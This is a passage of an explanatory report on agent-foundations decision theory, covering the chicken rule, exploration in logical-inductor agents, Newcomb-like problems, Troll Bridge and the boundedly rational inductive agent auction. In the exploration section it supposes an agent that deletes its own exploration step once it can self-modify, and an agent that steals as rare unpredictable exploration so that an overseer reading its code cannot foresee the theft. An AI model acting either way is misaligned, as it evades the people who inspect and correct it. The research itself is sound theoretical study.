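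Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the 5. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5.

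The usual fix is the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any act that the system proves it will not take. The rule is the agent's first step in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits it to Vladimir Nesov. If the system proves only true sentences, it can never prove that the agent will avoid an act, since the agent would respond by taking it. Without such a proof, the system cannot derive worthless claims about what the avoided act would yield.

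Garrabrant treats exploration as the counterpart of this rule, triggered when the agent assigns a low probability to taking an action instead of when it proves that it won't take it. A proof-based agent with a sound logic never triggers the rule, but an exploring agent takes the worse act at a rate of about ε. At the talk, a listener complained about adding an edge case that the agent only pretends it will act on. Garrabrant replied that the agent will act on it, and agreed that this is "pretty awful".

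Benson-Tilsen shows that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable in one model of proof-based agents. For each act, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a known order and records the first one it can prove. The only order guaranteed to produce the best act starts, for every act, with a value at least as high as any possible utility. If the agent could prove that it would avoid an act, it could also prove that the act yields this maximum, and would choose based on a false proof. A sound system has no such proof, so the agent records only true values.

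In a comment under Garrabrant's post, cousin_it pointed out that proof-based agents don't need the chicken rule if they have a halting oracle, a device that tells them which sentences are provable. cousin_it inferred that the 5-and-10 problem comes from approximating such agents rather than from the agents themselves. Benson-Tilsen's model also has a halting oracle, but its agent can do without a separate chicken rule only because its search order has the same effect.

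Eisenstat argued that proofs can also solve the problem for logical inductors. The inductor would have to give probability 1 to everything already proved and keep its prices consistent with propositional logic. The agent's utility is the amount it takes divided by 10, so "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a short proof. Once that sentence has probability 1, "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" must have the same price as "A_n = 10". The ratio of these prices is the conditional probability of U_n = 1 given A_n = 10, so it equals 1 however rich the hostile trader is, as long as the price of "A_n = 10" isn't zero.

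Eisenstat's solution works for this example, but Eisenstat added that the example was only an illustration. Logical induction is meant for problems where the agent cannot prove in time what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. In those problems, a hostile trader can still misprice an action that the agent never tries.

### What exploration costs

Trying a bad act 1% of the time loses little when the choice is between $5 and $10, but it could be disastrous for an agent that makes many kinds of decisions. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 post, argues that an agent that keeps exploring forever is certain to end in catastrophe if some acts do irreversible harm, such as firing a full nuclear arsenal. The post predicts that an agent will remove its exploration step as soon as it can modify itself, and favors exploring only when the agent expects the value of the information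 to outweigh the losses.

That alternative has a similar weakness. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments, already explores in this way. But if its initial beliefs give high probability to a world where deviating from one course of action leads to hell, it will never deviate and so never discover the mistake. The post suggests letting the agent defer to a human early on, when it suspects a trap. A commenter doubted that an agent would remove exploration, since an agent that understood what exploration was for could see that removing it would leave no way to reason about alternatives.

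Another commenter argued that simpler agents do most of the exploring. Each A_n is a separate program that makes its own choice, and a larger program can learn from the results of smaller ones, so any particular agent runs only a small risk. The post's author replied that the standard design still requires infinitely many exploratory acts in total, so learning from other agents would not reduce the amount of exploration.

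Exploration can also mislead an agent about the results of its actions. Garrabrant points out that an agent may take an action because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration clause forces it, and that others may be able to predict one but not the other. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, where the interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants someone who would not steal. If the agent steals only as rare, unpredictable exploration, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. Stealing then looks profitable to the agent, even though an agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

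Lowering ε reduces the harm but makes the estimates worse. If an act has a 1% probability, an error of 0.001 in the price of "the agent takes this act and succeeds" changes the estimated chance of success by 10 percentage points. At 0.1%, the same error makes the estimate useless.

### Letting the rate fall to zero

One compromise is to explore less as the agent learns. *Density Zero Exploration*, a 2017 post that credits the idea to Garrabrant, shows that not every rate of decline works. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n, the probabilities sum to 1 over all days. A rich enough trader can then survive the few times the agent tries the better act, and keep the agent from choosing it the rest of the time.

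A rate of 1/n does not reliably avoid this. Although 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the trader can choose to interfere only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on. The probabilities on those days again add up to 1, and those may be the days that matter most. In the discussion of *What Would I Do*, Garrabrant describes how traders could stop exploration on such days altogether. One of them holds the price of the neglected act just above the threshold, so the exploration clause never applies. It pays slightly more than 1/n for each worthless share, but its total loss is finite if the days are sparse enough.

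The solution is to guarantee enough exploration on every set of days that a trader could pick out. The designer gives each efficiently computable set of days X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of exploring on day n is the sum of p(X)/k over all the sets X that contain n, where n is the kth member of X. This probability tends to zero as n grows. But on any infinite set X, the exploration probabilities add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 1%, for example, the agent explores on day 2²⁰ with a probability of at least 1 in 2,000, compared with about 1 in a million under the 1/n rule.

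*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) found a gap in the obvious proof that this exploration happens infinitely often. The proof relies on a trader that profits by selling the exploration sentence if the agent explores too rarely. If results reach the market only after long delays, that trader may run up unlimited possible debts while it waits. If it limits its trades to avoid this, it may never make unlimited profits. The author later withdrew the objection as a practical concern, because it is enough for results to arrive promptly on some infinite subset of those days.

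A falling exploration rate makes the losses from exploration negligible in the long run only if the effects of each act are short-lived. If some act would permanently destroy everything the agent values, the agent must never take it, but the schedule still requires the agent to try every act infinitely often.

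## What does a logical-inductor agent choose in Newcomb-like problems?

LIEDT and LICDT both take two boxes in Newcomb's problem against some predictors and one box against others, even though their names suggest that LIEDT should take one box and LICDT should take both. The results depend on how much the predictor knows, how the agent explores, and how much the agent knows about itself. Abram Demski worked out most of the cases below.

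### A predictor with the same prices

Suppose the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. On day n it reads P_n(one box), the price of the sentence "the agent takes one box", and puts in a share of the prize equal to that price. The agent's utility is

U_n = 10 × P_n(one box) − I(one box)

where I(one box) is 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if it takes both. The full prize is worth 10, and leaving the transparent box behind costs 1. An agent that always takes one box comes to earn 9 a round, and an agent that always takes both comes to earn 0.

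LIEDT learns to take both boxes whenever it isn't exploring. To see why, write p for today's price of "one box". The utility depends only on p and the act, so if the inductor knows p, then

E_n(U_n | one box) = 10p − 1

E_n(U_n | both boxes) = 10p

The inductor learns p, because logical inductors develop accurate beliefs about their own prices. Conditioning on a very improbable act could distort those beliefs, but exploration keeps the probability of each act at about ε/2 or more, so conditioning can multiply the average error about p by at most 2/ε. That factor is 200 when ε is 1%, but it doesn't matter in the long run because the error shrinks to zero. Eventually the two expectations are accurate enough that the one for taking both boxes is higher by 1, whatever p is.

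The agent then takes one box only when it is exploring, and p falls to about 0.5%. It earns 10p − p = 9p, or 0.045 a round. Taking one box whenever it wasn't exploring would have earned it 8.955 a round. LICDT uses only the exploratory rounds, but the gap there is also 1, and it too ends up near zero.

Garrabrant gives a version in which the agent takes $5 or $10 and its utility is

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000

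An agent that always took the $5 would get 0.105 a round, and one that always took the $10 would get 0.01. The logical-inductor agent still learns to take the $10, because its exploratory choices don't change P_n(A_n = 5).

The agent's choice in this case depends on its knowledge of itself. The predictor knows only the probability p of the choice, and the agent knows p too, so it learns nothing new about the box from its act. Jeffrey and Eells made the same argument about people who know the beliefs and desires behind their own choices. The argument requires the agent to know p as well as the predictor does, but not to know which act it will take.

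### A predictor that knows the act

If the predictor knows the act itself, the price drops out of the utility:

U_n = 10 × I(one box) − I(one box) = 9 × I(one box)

Taking one box now earns 9 and taking both earns 0, in exploratory rounds as well as ordinary ones. Both agents learn this and take one box.

This choice is surprising for an agent modelled on CDT. The predictor foresees LICDT's experiments, which violates the condition that MacDermott and colleagues set for them. The experiments therefore don't break the link between the act and the prediction, and LICDT treats the prediction as though the act had caused it. An agent that learns about causes only by experimenting can't discover that the prediction came before the act if the predictor always foresees the act.

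The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose the predictor sees the act with probability r, independently of everything the agent knows, and otherwise relies on the price p. Then

E_n(U_n | one box) = 10 × (r + (1 − r)p) − 1

E_n(U_n | both boxes) = 10 × (1 − r)p

The gap is 10r − 1, so both agents take one box as long as r is above 10%. With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, r only has to be above 0.1%. The choice depends on what the predictor knows about the agent's act that the agent doesn't know when it chooses.

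### A letter from a blackmailer

XOR blackmail is a problem that philosophers usually count against EDT. A disaster that would cost the agent 2 happens with probability 1%, and the agent can't predict it. A dishonest researcher can predict both the disaster and the agent's behaviour. The researcher asks the agent by letter for a payment of 1 if exactly one of two things is true ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two"): there is a disaster, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. The agent knows this rule.

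| Is there a disaster? | Would the agent pay? | Does the letter arrive? | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | −2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | −2 |

Paying never prevents a disaster. An agent that always refuses loses 0.02 a round on average, and an agent that always pays loses 1.01, because it also gets a letter and pays in 99% of rounds. The usual view is that EDT pays once the letter has arrived, because paying would be evidence that no disaster has happened, while CDT refuses because paying can't change whether one has.

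LICDT, however, learns to pay. It judges each act by what happened in exploratory rounds when a letter had arrived. If it explored by paying, the researcher had foreseen the payment, so the letter meant there was no disaster and the agent's utility was −1. If it explored by refusing, the letter meant there was a disaster, and the utility was −2. The inductor learns both numbers, so LICDT pays whenever it gets a letter and isn't exploring. LIEDT pays for the same reason.

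Both agents refuse if the researcher knows only what they know about themselves. Suppose the agent usually pays, and the researcher expects it to. A letter then means there is no disaster, so paying gives −1 and an unforeseen refusal gives 0. If the agent usually refuses, a letter means there is a disaster, so refusing gives −2 and an unforeseen payment gives −3. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases.

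The outcome again depends on what the predictor knows, since LICDT pays only because the researcher foresees its experiments. Paying also requires that the agent see the letter before choosing. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) shows that an agent that chooses its response before seeing the letter learns to refuse, because neither response changes the chance of a disaster.

### Refusing for a bad reason

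Demski later found that both agents can refuse the blackmailer if they instead explore using a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, under which an agent that is more than 1 − ε confident of taking some act takes a different one. The finding applies when disasters are much rarer than exploration.

Suppose the agent paid in at least a fraction ε of all rounds. The researcher sends a letter only when he expects payment or there has been a disaster, and disasters are far rarer than payments. The agent would therefore learn that it nearly always pays when it gets a letter, and its confidence that it will pay would rise above 1 − ε. The chicken rule would then make it refuse. The researcher would foresee this and send no letter unless there was a disaster. So the agent can't be paying that often. In most rounds the researcher finds that the agent would refuse, and sends no letter.

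The following estimate of how often the agent would pay is original to this report. Let d be the probability of a disaster and q the proportion of rounds in which the agent would pay if it got a letter, and assume that the two are independent. Letters that the agent pays arrive at a rate of q(1 − d), and letters that it refuses arrive at a rate of (1 − q)d. Expected utility always favours paying, so only the chicken rule produces refusals, and it holds the share of letters paid at about 1 − ε. This gives

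q / (1 − q) = (d / (1 − d)) × ((1 − ε) / ε)

With ε at 1%, the results are:

| Chance of a disaster | Rounds in which the agent would pay | Average loss | Average loss if it always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.515 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0099% | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

So the rule helps a great deal when disasters are rare, but only partly when they are as common as in the original problem. Even where it works, the agent's expectations still favour paying, and it refuses only because it assigns too high a probability to paying.

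The chicken rule also makes the agent do badly in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent saw the large box full infinitely often. It would have taken only that box each time, so its confidence that it does so when the box is full would approach 1. But once that confidence passed 1 − ε, the chicken rule would make it take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty. The agent therefore sees the large box full only finitely many times, and the box is empty in every round after that.

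In the formula, this is blackmail with d = 0. Rare disasters give the blackmailed agent a few letters that it can refuse, but a perfect predictor never shows a full box to an agent that is about to take both. The exploration rule therefore decides both cases, saving the agent money under blackmail and losing it the prize here, regardless of which act the agent expects to be better. Other ways of exploring do only a little better.

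### The imitator

Garrabrant considers a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, its occasional random defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so they do better than cooperating and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually notices and defects too, but the agent treats this as a change in its environment unrelated to its own choice.

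The payoffs from Yudkowsky and Soares's version show how much this costs. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p, its estimate of the chance that the agent will cooperate. Then

E[U | cooperate] = p × $1,000,000

E[U | defect] = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Defecting is always $1,000 better. With 1% exploration, the agent ends up cooperating in 0.5% of rounds and earning about $6,000 a round, whereas an agent that cooperated whenever it wasn't exploring would earn about $995,000.

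This is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with an equal-power predictor, and the agent's knowledge of p again removes the correlation between its act and the opponent's. The result would be different against an exact copy running the same program on the same inputs. The copy would explore in the same rounds and in the same way, so the two acts would always match, and the agent would learn that cooperating earns $1,000,000 and defecting earns $1,000.

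*Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 post, uses an opponent called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the agent's probability of cooperating. This is meant to make cooperation worthwhile, but LIEDT and LICDT both defect against NicerBot. The post attributes this to exploration, which shows an agent what happens when it takes an act unpredictably. In Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, the large rewards go to agents that take an act predictably.

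The post describes two problems with the obvious response of making the experiments predictable to others. If the agent can also predict its own experiments, its expectations about acts it knows it won't take become unreliable again. Predictable experiments would teach the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they could also teach it to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because an opponent that foresees unconditional cooperation does best by defecting.

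### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In the cases so far, the predictor knew at least as much about the agent as the agent did. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides, while the agent can simulate the predictor in full detail. The extra computing power seems to hurt the agent in this problem.

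*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works out a version of Newcomb's problem for agents that search for proofs. It uses two standard axiom systems: Peano arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers, and the set theory ZFC, which can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. Each agent looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then smaller sums, and takes the first act for which it finds one.

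If the agent reasons in ZFC and the predictor in Peano arithmetic, the agent takes one box. It can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing exactly when the agent one-boxes, so it can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, and the predictor fills the box.

If the two systems are swapped and the predictor is limited to short proofs, the agent can work out whether the predictor fills the box, but it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the agent finds no proof of anything better than the $1,000 it gets by taking both, so it again takes both. The predictor can prove all this, so it leaves the box empty. The post mentions that the agent might still be right to take both boxes, since it has no proof that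 the predictor's axioms are even consistent.

For logical inductors, the difference between the two kinds of strength disappears. As Demski points out, an inductor with enough computing time learns to trust stronger axioms, so the predictor can simply be an inductor that has run for less time. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) gives it one day less:

U_n = $1,000,000 × P_{n−1}(one box) + $1,000 × I(both boxes)

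The agent can look up yesterday's price, which is a fixed number. If the agent usually takes one box, that price is close to 1, and exploratory rounds show that taking both earns about $1,001,000, so the agent switches to taking both. It switches because of its knowledge of itself, which here includes knowing exactly what the predictor has predicted about it. Poor prediction is not the cause, since even a much weaker inductor eventually predicts the agent correctly if the agent settles on either act.

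The 2018 post tries to fix this by limiting what the agent knows when it decides whether to explore. The agent bases that decision on prices from a much earlier day k. The predictor uses later prices, so it can foresee the exploration and leaves the large box nearly empty when the agent explores by taking both boxes. Under reasonable assumptions, the agent then takes one box.

But the agent also has to judge the act it doesn't take by the old prices, which can be badly out of date. The post adds a $1,000,000 bonus for taking both boxes if a sentence X is true. The best policy is to take both boxes only if X is true, and the predictor gives X a probability of one half, so it expects one-boxing half the time. Suppose the agent knows today that X is false. Taking one box earns $500,000. Taking both would earn only $1,000 if the predictor had foreseen it. But the prices from day k still give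 X a probability of one half, so the agent values taking both at $1,000 plus half of the bonus, or $501,000, and wrongly takes both. The post also proposed a more elaborate way of combining old and new prices, but its author later wrote that it doesn't quite work.

### Troll Bridge

Exploration causes a different problem when something in the environment reacts to it. In *Troll Bridge*, a post presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent must decide whether to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and staying put has a utility of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10. In the simplest version, the agent reasons by proofs, and it crosses for a dumb reason if its axioms are inconsistent, because it could then prove anything, including that crossing is a good idea.

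That agent refuses to cross, which is defensible because it acts only on proofs and can't prove its own axioms consistent. The post presents a probabilistic agent as the more serious case, because it should be able to weigh a small risk against a large gain. This agent gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses, which is called the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays put in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

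The argument that the agent will refuse to cross uses Löb's theorem, as the argument about the $5 and the $10 did. Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose the agent's axioms prove B. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. It would therefore cross only if the chicken rule forced it to.
3. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, so B would be true.
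4. The axioms thus prove that if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, they prove B.

The agent becomes certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it does not cross. Neither the size of the damage nor how likely the agent thinks the chicken rule is to apply changes this choice. The agent would give up a gain of 10 even if the explosion caused a loss of only 0.000001.

One reader of the post restated the reasoning in a way that makes it sound sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, so its axioms must be inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up. This defends the agent that needs proofs better than it defends the probabilistic one, whose only evidence against crossing is that it would judge crossing to be bad.

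Experience doesn't help either if the troll also counts exploration as a dumb reason for crossing. According to the post, an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting its payoff of 10 in every ordinary round, until it finds the proof and stops. By contrast, a simple reinforcement learner that never reasons about proofs will keep crossing if its initial estimate of the benefit is high enough. The logical-inductor agent fails because its exploration rule gives the troll something to react to and because it can prove things about its own behaviour.

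It is uncertain whether every logical inductor would stop crossing. When Demski sketched the argument in 2017, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he didn't believe it, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money favored crossing. Demski answered that such a trader would lose all its money if the inductor raised a sentence's price to $1 as soon as someone proved it.

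*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) took up Christiano's question and concluded that an inductor of the kind Demski described probably fails. The standard inductor may fail too, because of a loophole in how it limits traders' bets. Once a sentence has a proof, buying its shares carries no risk, so even a trader with little money can buy an enormous number of them and overwhelm the other traders. A proof that crossing is bad would then stop the agent from crossing, which is the condition that Löb's theorem requires.

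The loophole also affects the $5 and $10 case. Garrabrant's rich trader kept the agent from taking the $10 because no other trader had enough money to correct the price. If the inductor sees a proof that taking the $10 pays more, a trader with little money can correct the price. The post therefore rejects Garrabrant's argument, but states a strong suspicion that choosing the order in which proofs arrive could still make any logical inductor settle on either act.

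To get an agent across the bridge, the post limits how many shares each trader can buy at once, even of a proved sentence. A proof that crossing is bad might then fail to move the price enough, which breaks the argument from Löb's theorem. The designer also gives a large budget to an "enforcer", a trader that supports the price of a successful crossing. In this version, crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. Other traders can bet against the enforcer only by selling it shares for at most 51 cents, and nearly all those shares pay $1 because the bridge explodes only in exploratory rounds. With a large enough budget, the enforcer should outlast them.

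The solution assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings, and it relies on a result about gamblers going broke that the author was confident of but hadn't proved. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, since a trader that increased its bets fast enough could exploit it, although the author says that all the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold for it. The author calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects a proper solution not to use exploration. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a 2021 post that defends EDT's way of evaluating acts, still describes Troll Bridge as "real and concerning" but suggests possible solutions, including one that keeps an agent's counterfactual expectations equal to its conditional ones without treating them as the same thing.

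## What does an auction among hypotheses choose?

The agents built on logical inductors go wrong because they know too much about their own choices or because their experiments mislead them. The boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) of Oesterheld and colleagues, by contrast, assigns no probabilities to its own acts and doesn't need to choose at random. It tries out advice that comes with a promised reward, and stops following advice if the actual reward keeps falling short of the promise. As a result, it takes one box against some predictors but not all.

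### Promises and tests

In each round the agent picks one of a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Only the current round counts, so the agent should take a blue box that pays well now even if doing so lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, an example Oesterheld gives in a podcast interview by Filan (2023).

A BRIA has to meet two conditions. The first, no overestimation, applies to the reward estimates it outputs with its choices. The average of estimate minus reward over the first T rounds must fall to zero or below as T grows. This condition alone does not constrain which options the agent chooses, since an agent could always take the worst option and estimate its reward accurately.

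The second condition, coverage, concerns the hypotheses and the rewards they promise. The agent "rejects" a hypothesis in any round where the promise exceeds the agent's own estimate. If that happens only finitely often, the condition demands nothing. If it happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by taking the option it recommended, and the tests must count against it. The hypothesis's record is

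record = sum over the test rounds of (reward received − reward promised)

and it has to go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A BRIA satisfies this for every hypothesis in some class, such as all programs that run within a given time limit.

If a hypothesis's promises are always met, its record never falls below zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least as high as the promises. Because the agent also isn't allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much.

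The paper explains why it doesn't work to drop the promises and follow whichever policy has earned the most when tried. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. Poor rounds offer 0.2 and 0.4, and rich rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. Policy A always picks the larger number. Policy B picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent happens to test A in the poor rounds and B in the rich ones, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. Promises correct for this. A hypothesis that follows policy A can promise 0.4 in the poor rounds and 0.9 in the rich ones, and it earns what it promised in both. For all the rounds to average out as they should, a BRIA must then earn an average of 0.9 in the rich rounds in the long run.

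### The auction

The criterion describes a BRIA but not how to build one. The paper builds one with the auction, in which the highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid in virtual money and collects the reward. The agent adopts the winning bid as its estimate. Each hypothesis starts with no money and receives an allowance every round. In the paper's example, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. A hypothesis that has less money than the reward it promises bids everything it has.

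The allowances shrink over time, but each hypothesis's total still grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

The proof that this agent doesn't overestimate relies on accounting for the hypotheses' money. Money enters through allowances and rewards and leaves through winning bids, and no hypothesis can bid more than it has. Total winning bids can therefore exceed total rewards by at most the total allowance. In the paper's example, the allowances total about 24 over the first million rounds, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.00002 a round.

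Coverage also follows from the allowances. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis can't afford to bid what it promised. Its allowances add up to infinity, so if it keeps being rejected, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, which are its tests.

Suppose one hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for an option that yields 0.2, while another accurately predicts 0.6 for a different option. Once the accurate hypothesis can afford its bid, the first must bid more than 0.6 to win, so it loses at least 0.4 each time it does. Even the largest allowance in the example, 14.4 over a million rounds, covers fewer than 40 such wins.

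Oesterheld explains a drawback of the auction to Filan by comparing it with logical induction. A logical inductor can test an unproven trader by letting it bet with a tiny budget, which hardly moves the prices. An agent can't test a recommended action this way, because it has to follow the recommendation to learn whether it was right. If a hypothesis recommends something disastrous, a BRIA will occasionally do it, though less and less often. The agent's choices therefore converge only in frequency. How long that takes depends on how soon the good hypotheses get money and how much the designer gives bad ones.

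The auction needs far less computation than the inductor, which must search for prices at which its traders' orders balance. A BRIA only runs its hypotheses and finds the highest bid. This takes barely longer than the hypotheses themselves, but the paper proves that some extra time is necessary. Otherwise, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

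### What a BRIA is sure to earn

The main theorem for Newcomb's problem concerns options with a guaranteed minimum payoff. Suppose that in each round t, a fast program can pick out an option a_t and compute a number L_t such that the agent receives at least L_t whenever it takes a_t. Then in the long run, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of L_t.

The proof considers the hypothesis that recommends a_t and promises L_t. Whenever the agent tests it, the reward is at least L_t, so the hypothesis's record can't fall below zero. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on, the agent's estimate is at least L_t. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn that much on average.

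This solves the problem Garrabrant found in the choice between $5 and $10, where a rich trader kept the agent from ever trying the $10. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" always earns the reward it promises, so a BRIA's average reward approaches 1. In the auction, a hypothesis can't bet against an option, only outbid other hypotheses, and if it wins, it has to earn the reward it promised.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, dividing the prizes by $1,001,000 puts them between 0 and 1. The agent then gets 0.999 whenever it takes one box and 0.001 whenever it takes both. The theorem applies with L = 0.999, and the agent can average that much only by taking one box in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The argument does not depend on what the agent would have found by taking both boxes in a round when it took one.

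A predictor that is right 99% of the time can't guarantee the million, but a companion theorem in the paper covers random payoffs. If the rewards from taking an option are independent draws whose mean a fast program can compute, a BRIA earns at least that mean on average. With this predictor, one-boxing averages 0.989 and two-boxing 0.011, so the BRIA again learns to one-box. This requires the predictor to be 99% accurate in the test rounds as well as the others.

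### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Some problems leave an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no consistent choice. The paper's example is the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which option a₀ always pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise.

A deterministic agent that knows every logical fact, including what its own program will output, cannot always take the option it knows to be worth more. If it knows that it will choose a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, so it would choose a₁. If it knows that it will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth nothing, so it would choose a₀. Either way, its choice would contradict what it knows.

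A BRIA avoids this difficulty. The hypothesis "take a₀ and get 1/2" always delivers what it promises, so the agent must average at least 1/2. Since the agent gets nothing whenever it takes a₁, it must take a₀ with a frequency that tends to 1. A rival hypothesis may promise a reward of 1 for a₁, and in a sense a₁ is worth that much in every round when the agent takes a₀. But the rival can collect only in rounds when the agent takes a₁, and in those rounds it pays its bid and receives nothing.

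EDT also recommends a₀, since E[U | a₀] is 1/2 and E[U | a₁] is 0. CDT's recommendation depends on which action the agent expects to take. If the agent is confident that it will take a₀, CDT recommends a₁, and if it is confident that it will take a₁, CDT recommends a₀.

### Why not minimise regret?

A large literature already existed on learning from rewards when the learner sees only the reward for the option it took. Its usual standard is regret, which is how much more reward the learner would have received by following the best of its advisers all along. A good learner's average regret per round should shrink to zero. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld calls this standard compelling and illustrates it with a chess beginner who gets advice from ten people, one of them a grandmaster. The beginner should learn to play at least as well as someone following the grandmaster's advice.

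Calculating regret means holding the contents of the boxes fixed and asking what another choice would have earned. This is a problem when the contents depend on the choice. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that always takes a₀ earns 1/2 when a₁ would have paid 1, so its regret is 1/2 per round. No deterministic agent can get its average regret below 1/4. Average regret can shrink to zero only if the agent randomises and the environment can't predict the draws. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can nearly always do this, but find it odd for a theory of rational choice to rely on it.

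Their stronger objection is a version of Newcomb's problem in which regret is lowest for the policy that earns least. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Then

one box pays 1/4 + p/2

both boxes pay p/4 more, which is 1/4 + 3p/4

average reward = 1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4

regret = p²/4

| p | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
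| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both the reward and the regret rise with p. An agent that minimises regret must therefore learn to take both boxes, and earns a third of what it could. In Oesterheld's more extreme spoken version, someone puts a million dollars in each box for every percentage point of probability that the agent chooses the left box, and the right box always gets one dollar extra. An agent that always chooses left earns $100 million, while a regret minimiser learns to choose right and ends up with $1.

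Defenders of CDT may not mind, since taking both boxes pays more than taking one whenever p is above zero. The paper acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the rational choice here, and says only that a theory shouldn't require the policy with the lowest reward. A second variant avoids the dispute by having both options pay 1/4 + p/2. Every policy then has zero regret, including the one that earns 1/4 a round when another would earn 3/4, because regret compares acts while holding the agent's probabilities fixed.

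### When the predictor knows only the probability

The paper presents a variant of Newcomb's problem but doesn't work out what a BRIA would do in it. The derivation is original to this report.

If the agent runs the deterministic auction and the predictor can run the agent's code, the BRIA learns to take one box. In this case, p is 1 in every round in which the agent takes one box and 0 in every round in which it takes both. Taking one box therefore always yields a reward of 3/4, and taking both always yields 1/4, so the guarantee theorem applies with L = 3/4.

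Suppose instead that the predictor knows p but can't tell which rounds are tests, perhaps because the agent picks them at random or because the predictor lacks the computing power to follow the auction. If p converges, taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2 in the limit, which is close to 3/4 only if the agent already takes one box nearly all the time. One-boxing is now guaranteed to pay only 1/4, which a two-boxer also earns.

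Now consider a hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises slightly less than they pay:

promise = 1/4 + 3p/4 − δ

where δ is a small positive number. Because the predictor doesn't foresee the tests, both boxes still pay about 1/4 + 3p/4 in the test rounds. The hypothesis keeps its promise in all but finitely many tests, so its record can't go to minus infinity, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the promise. Since the agent may not overestimate, and δ can be as small as we like, it must earn at least 1/4 + 3p/4 on average. But its average reward is

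1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4

which is high enough only if p = 0. The BRIA takes both boxes and earns 1/4.

The shortfall that rules out every nonzero p is p²/4, the same as the regret in the table. So with unforeseen tests, a BRIA ends up with the same p as the regret minimiser. If p never settles, a similar argument shows that it tends to zero on average, provided that one of the hypotheses can compute the current p. With the usual prizes, if the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent falls short of the two-box average by $1,000 × p, so p must again be zero.

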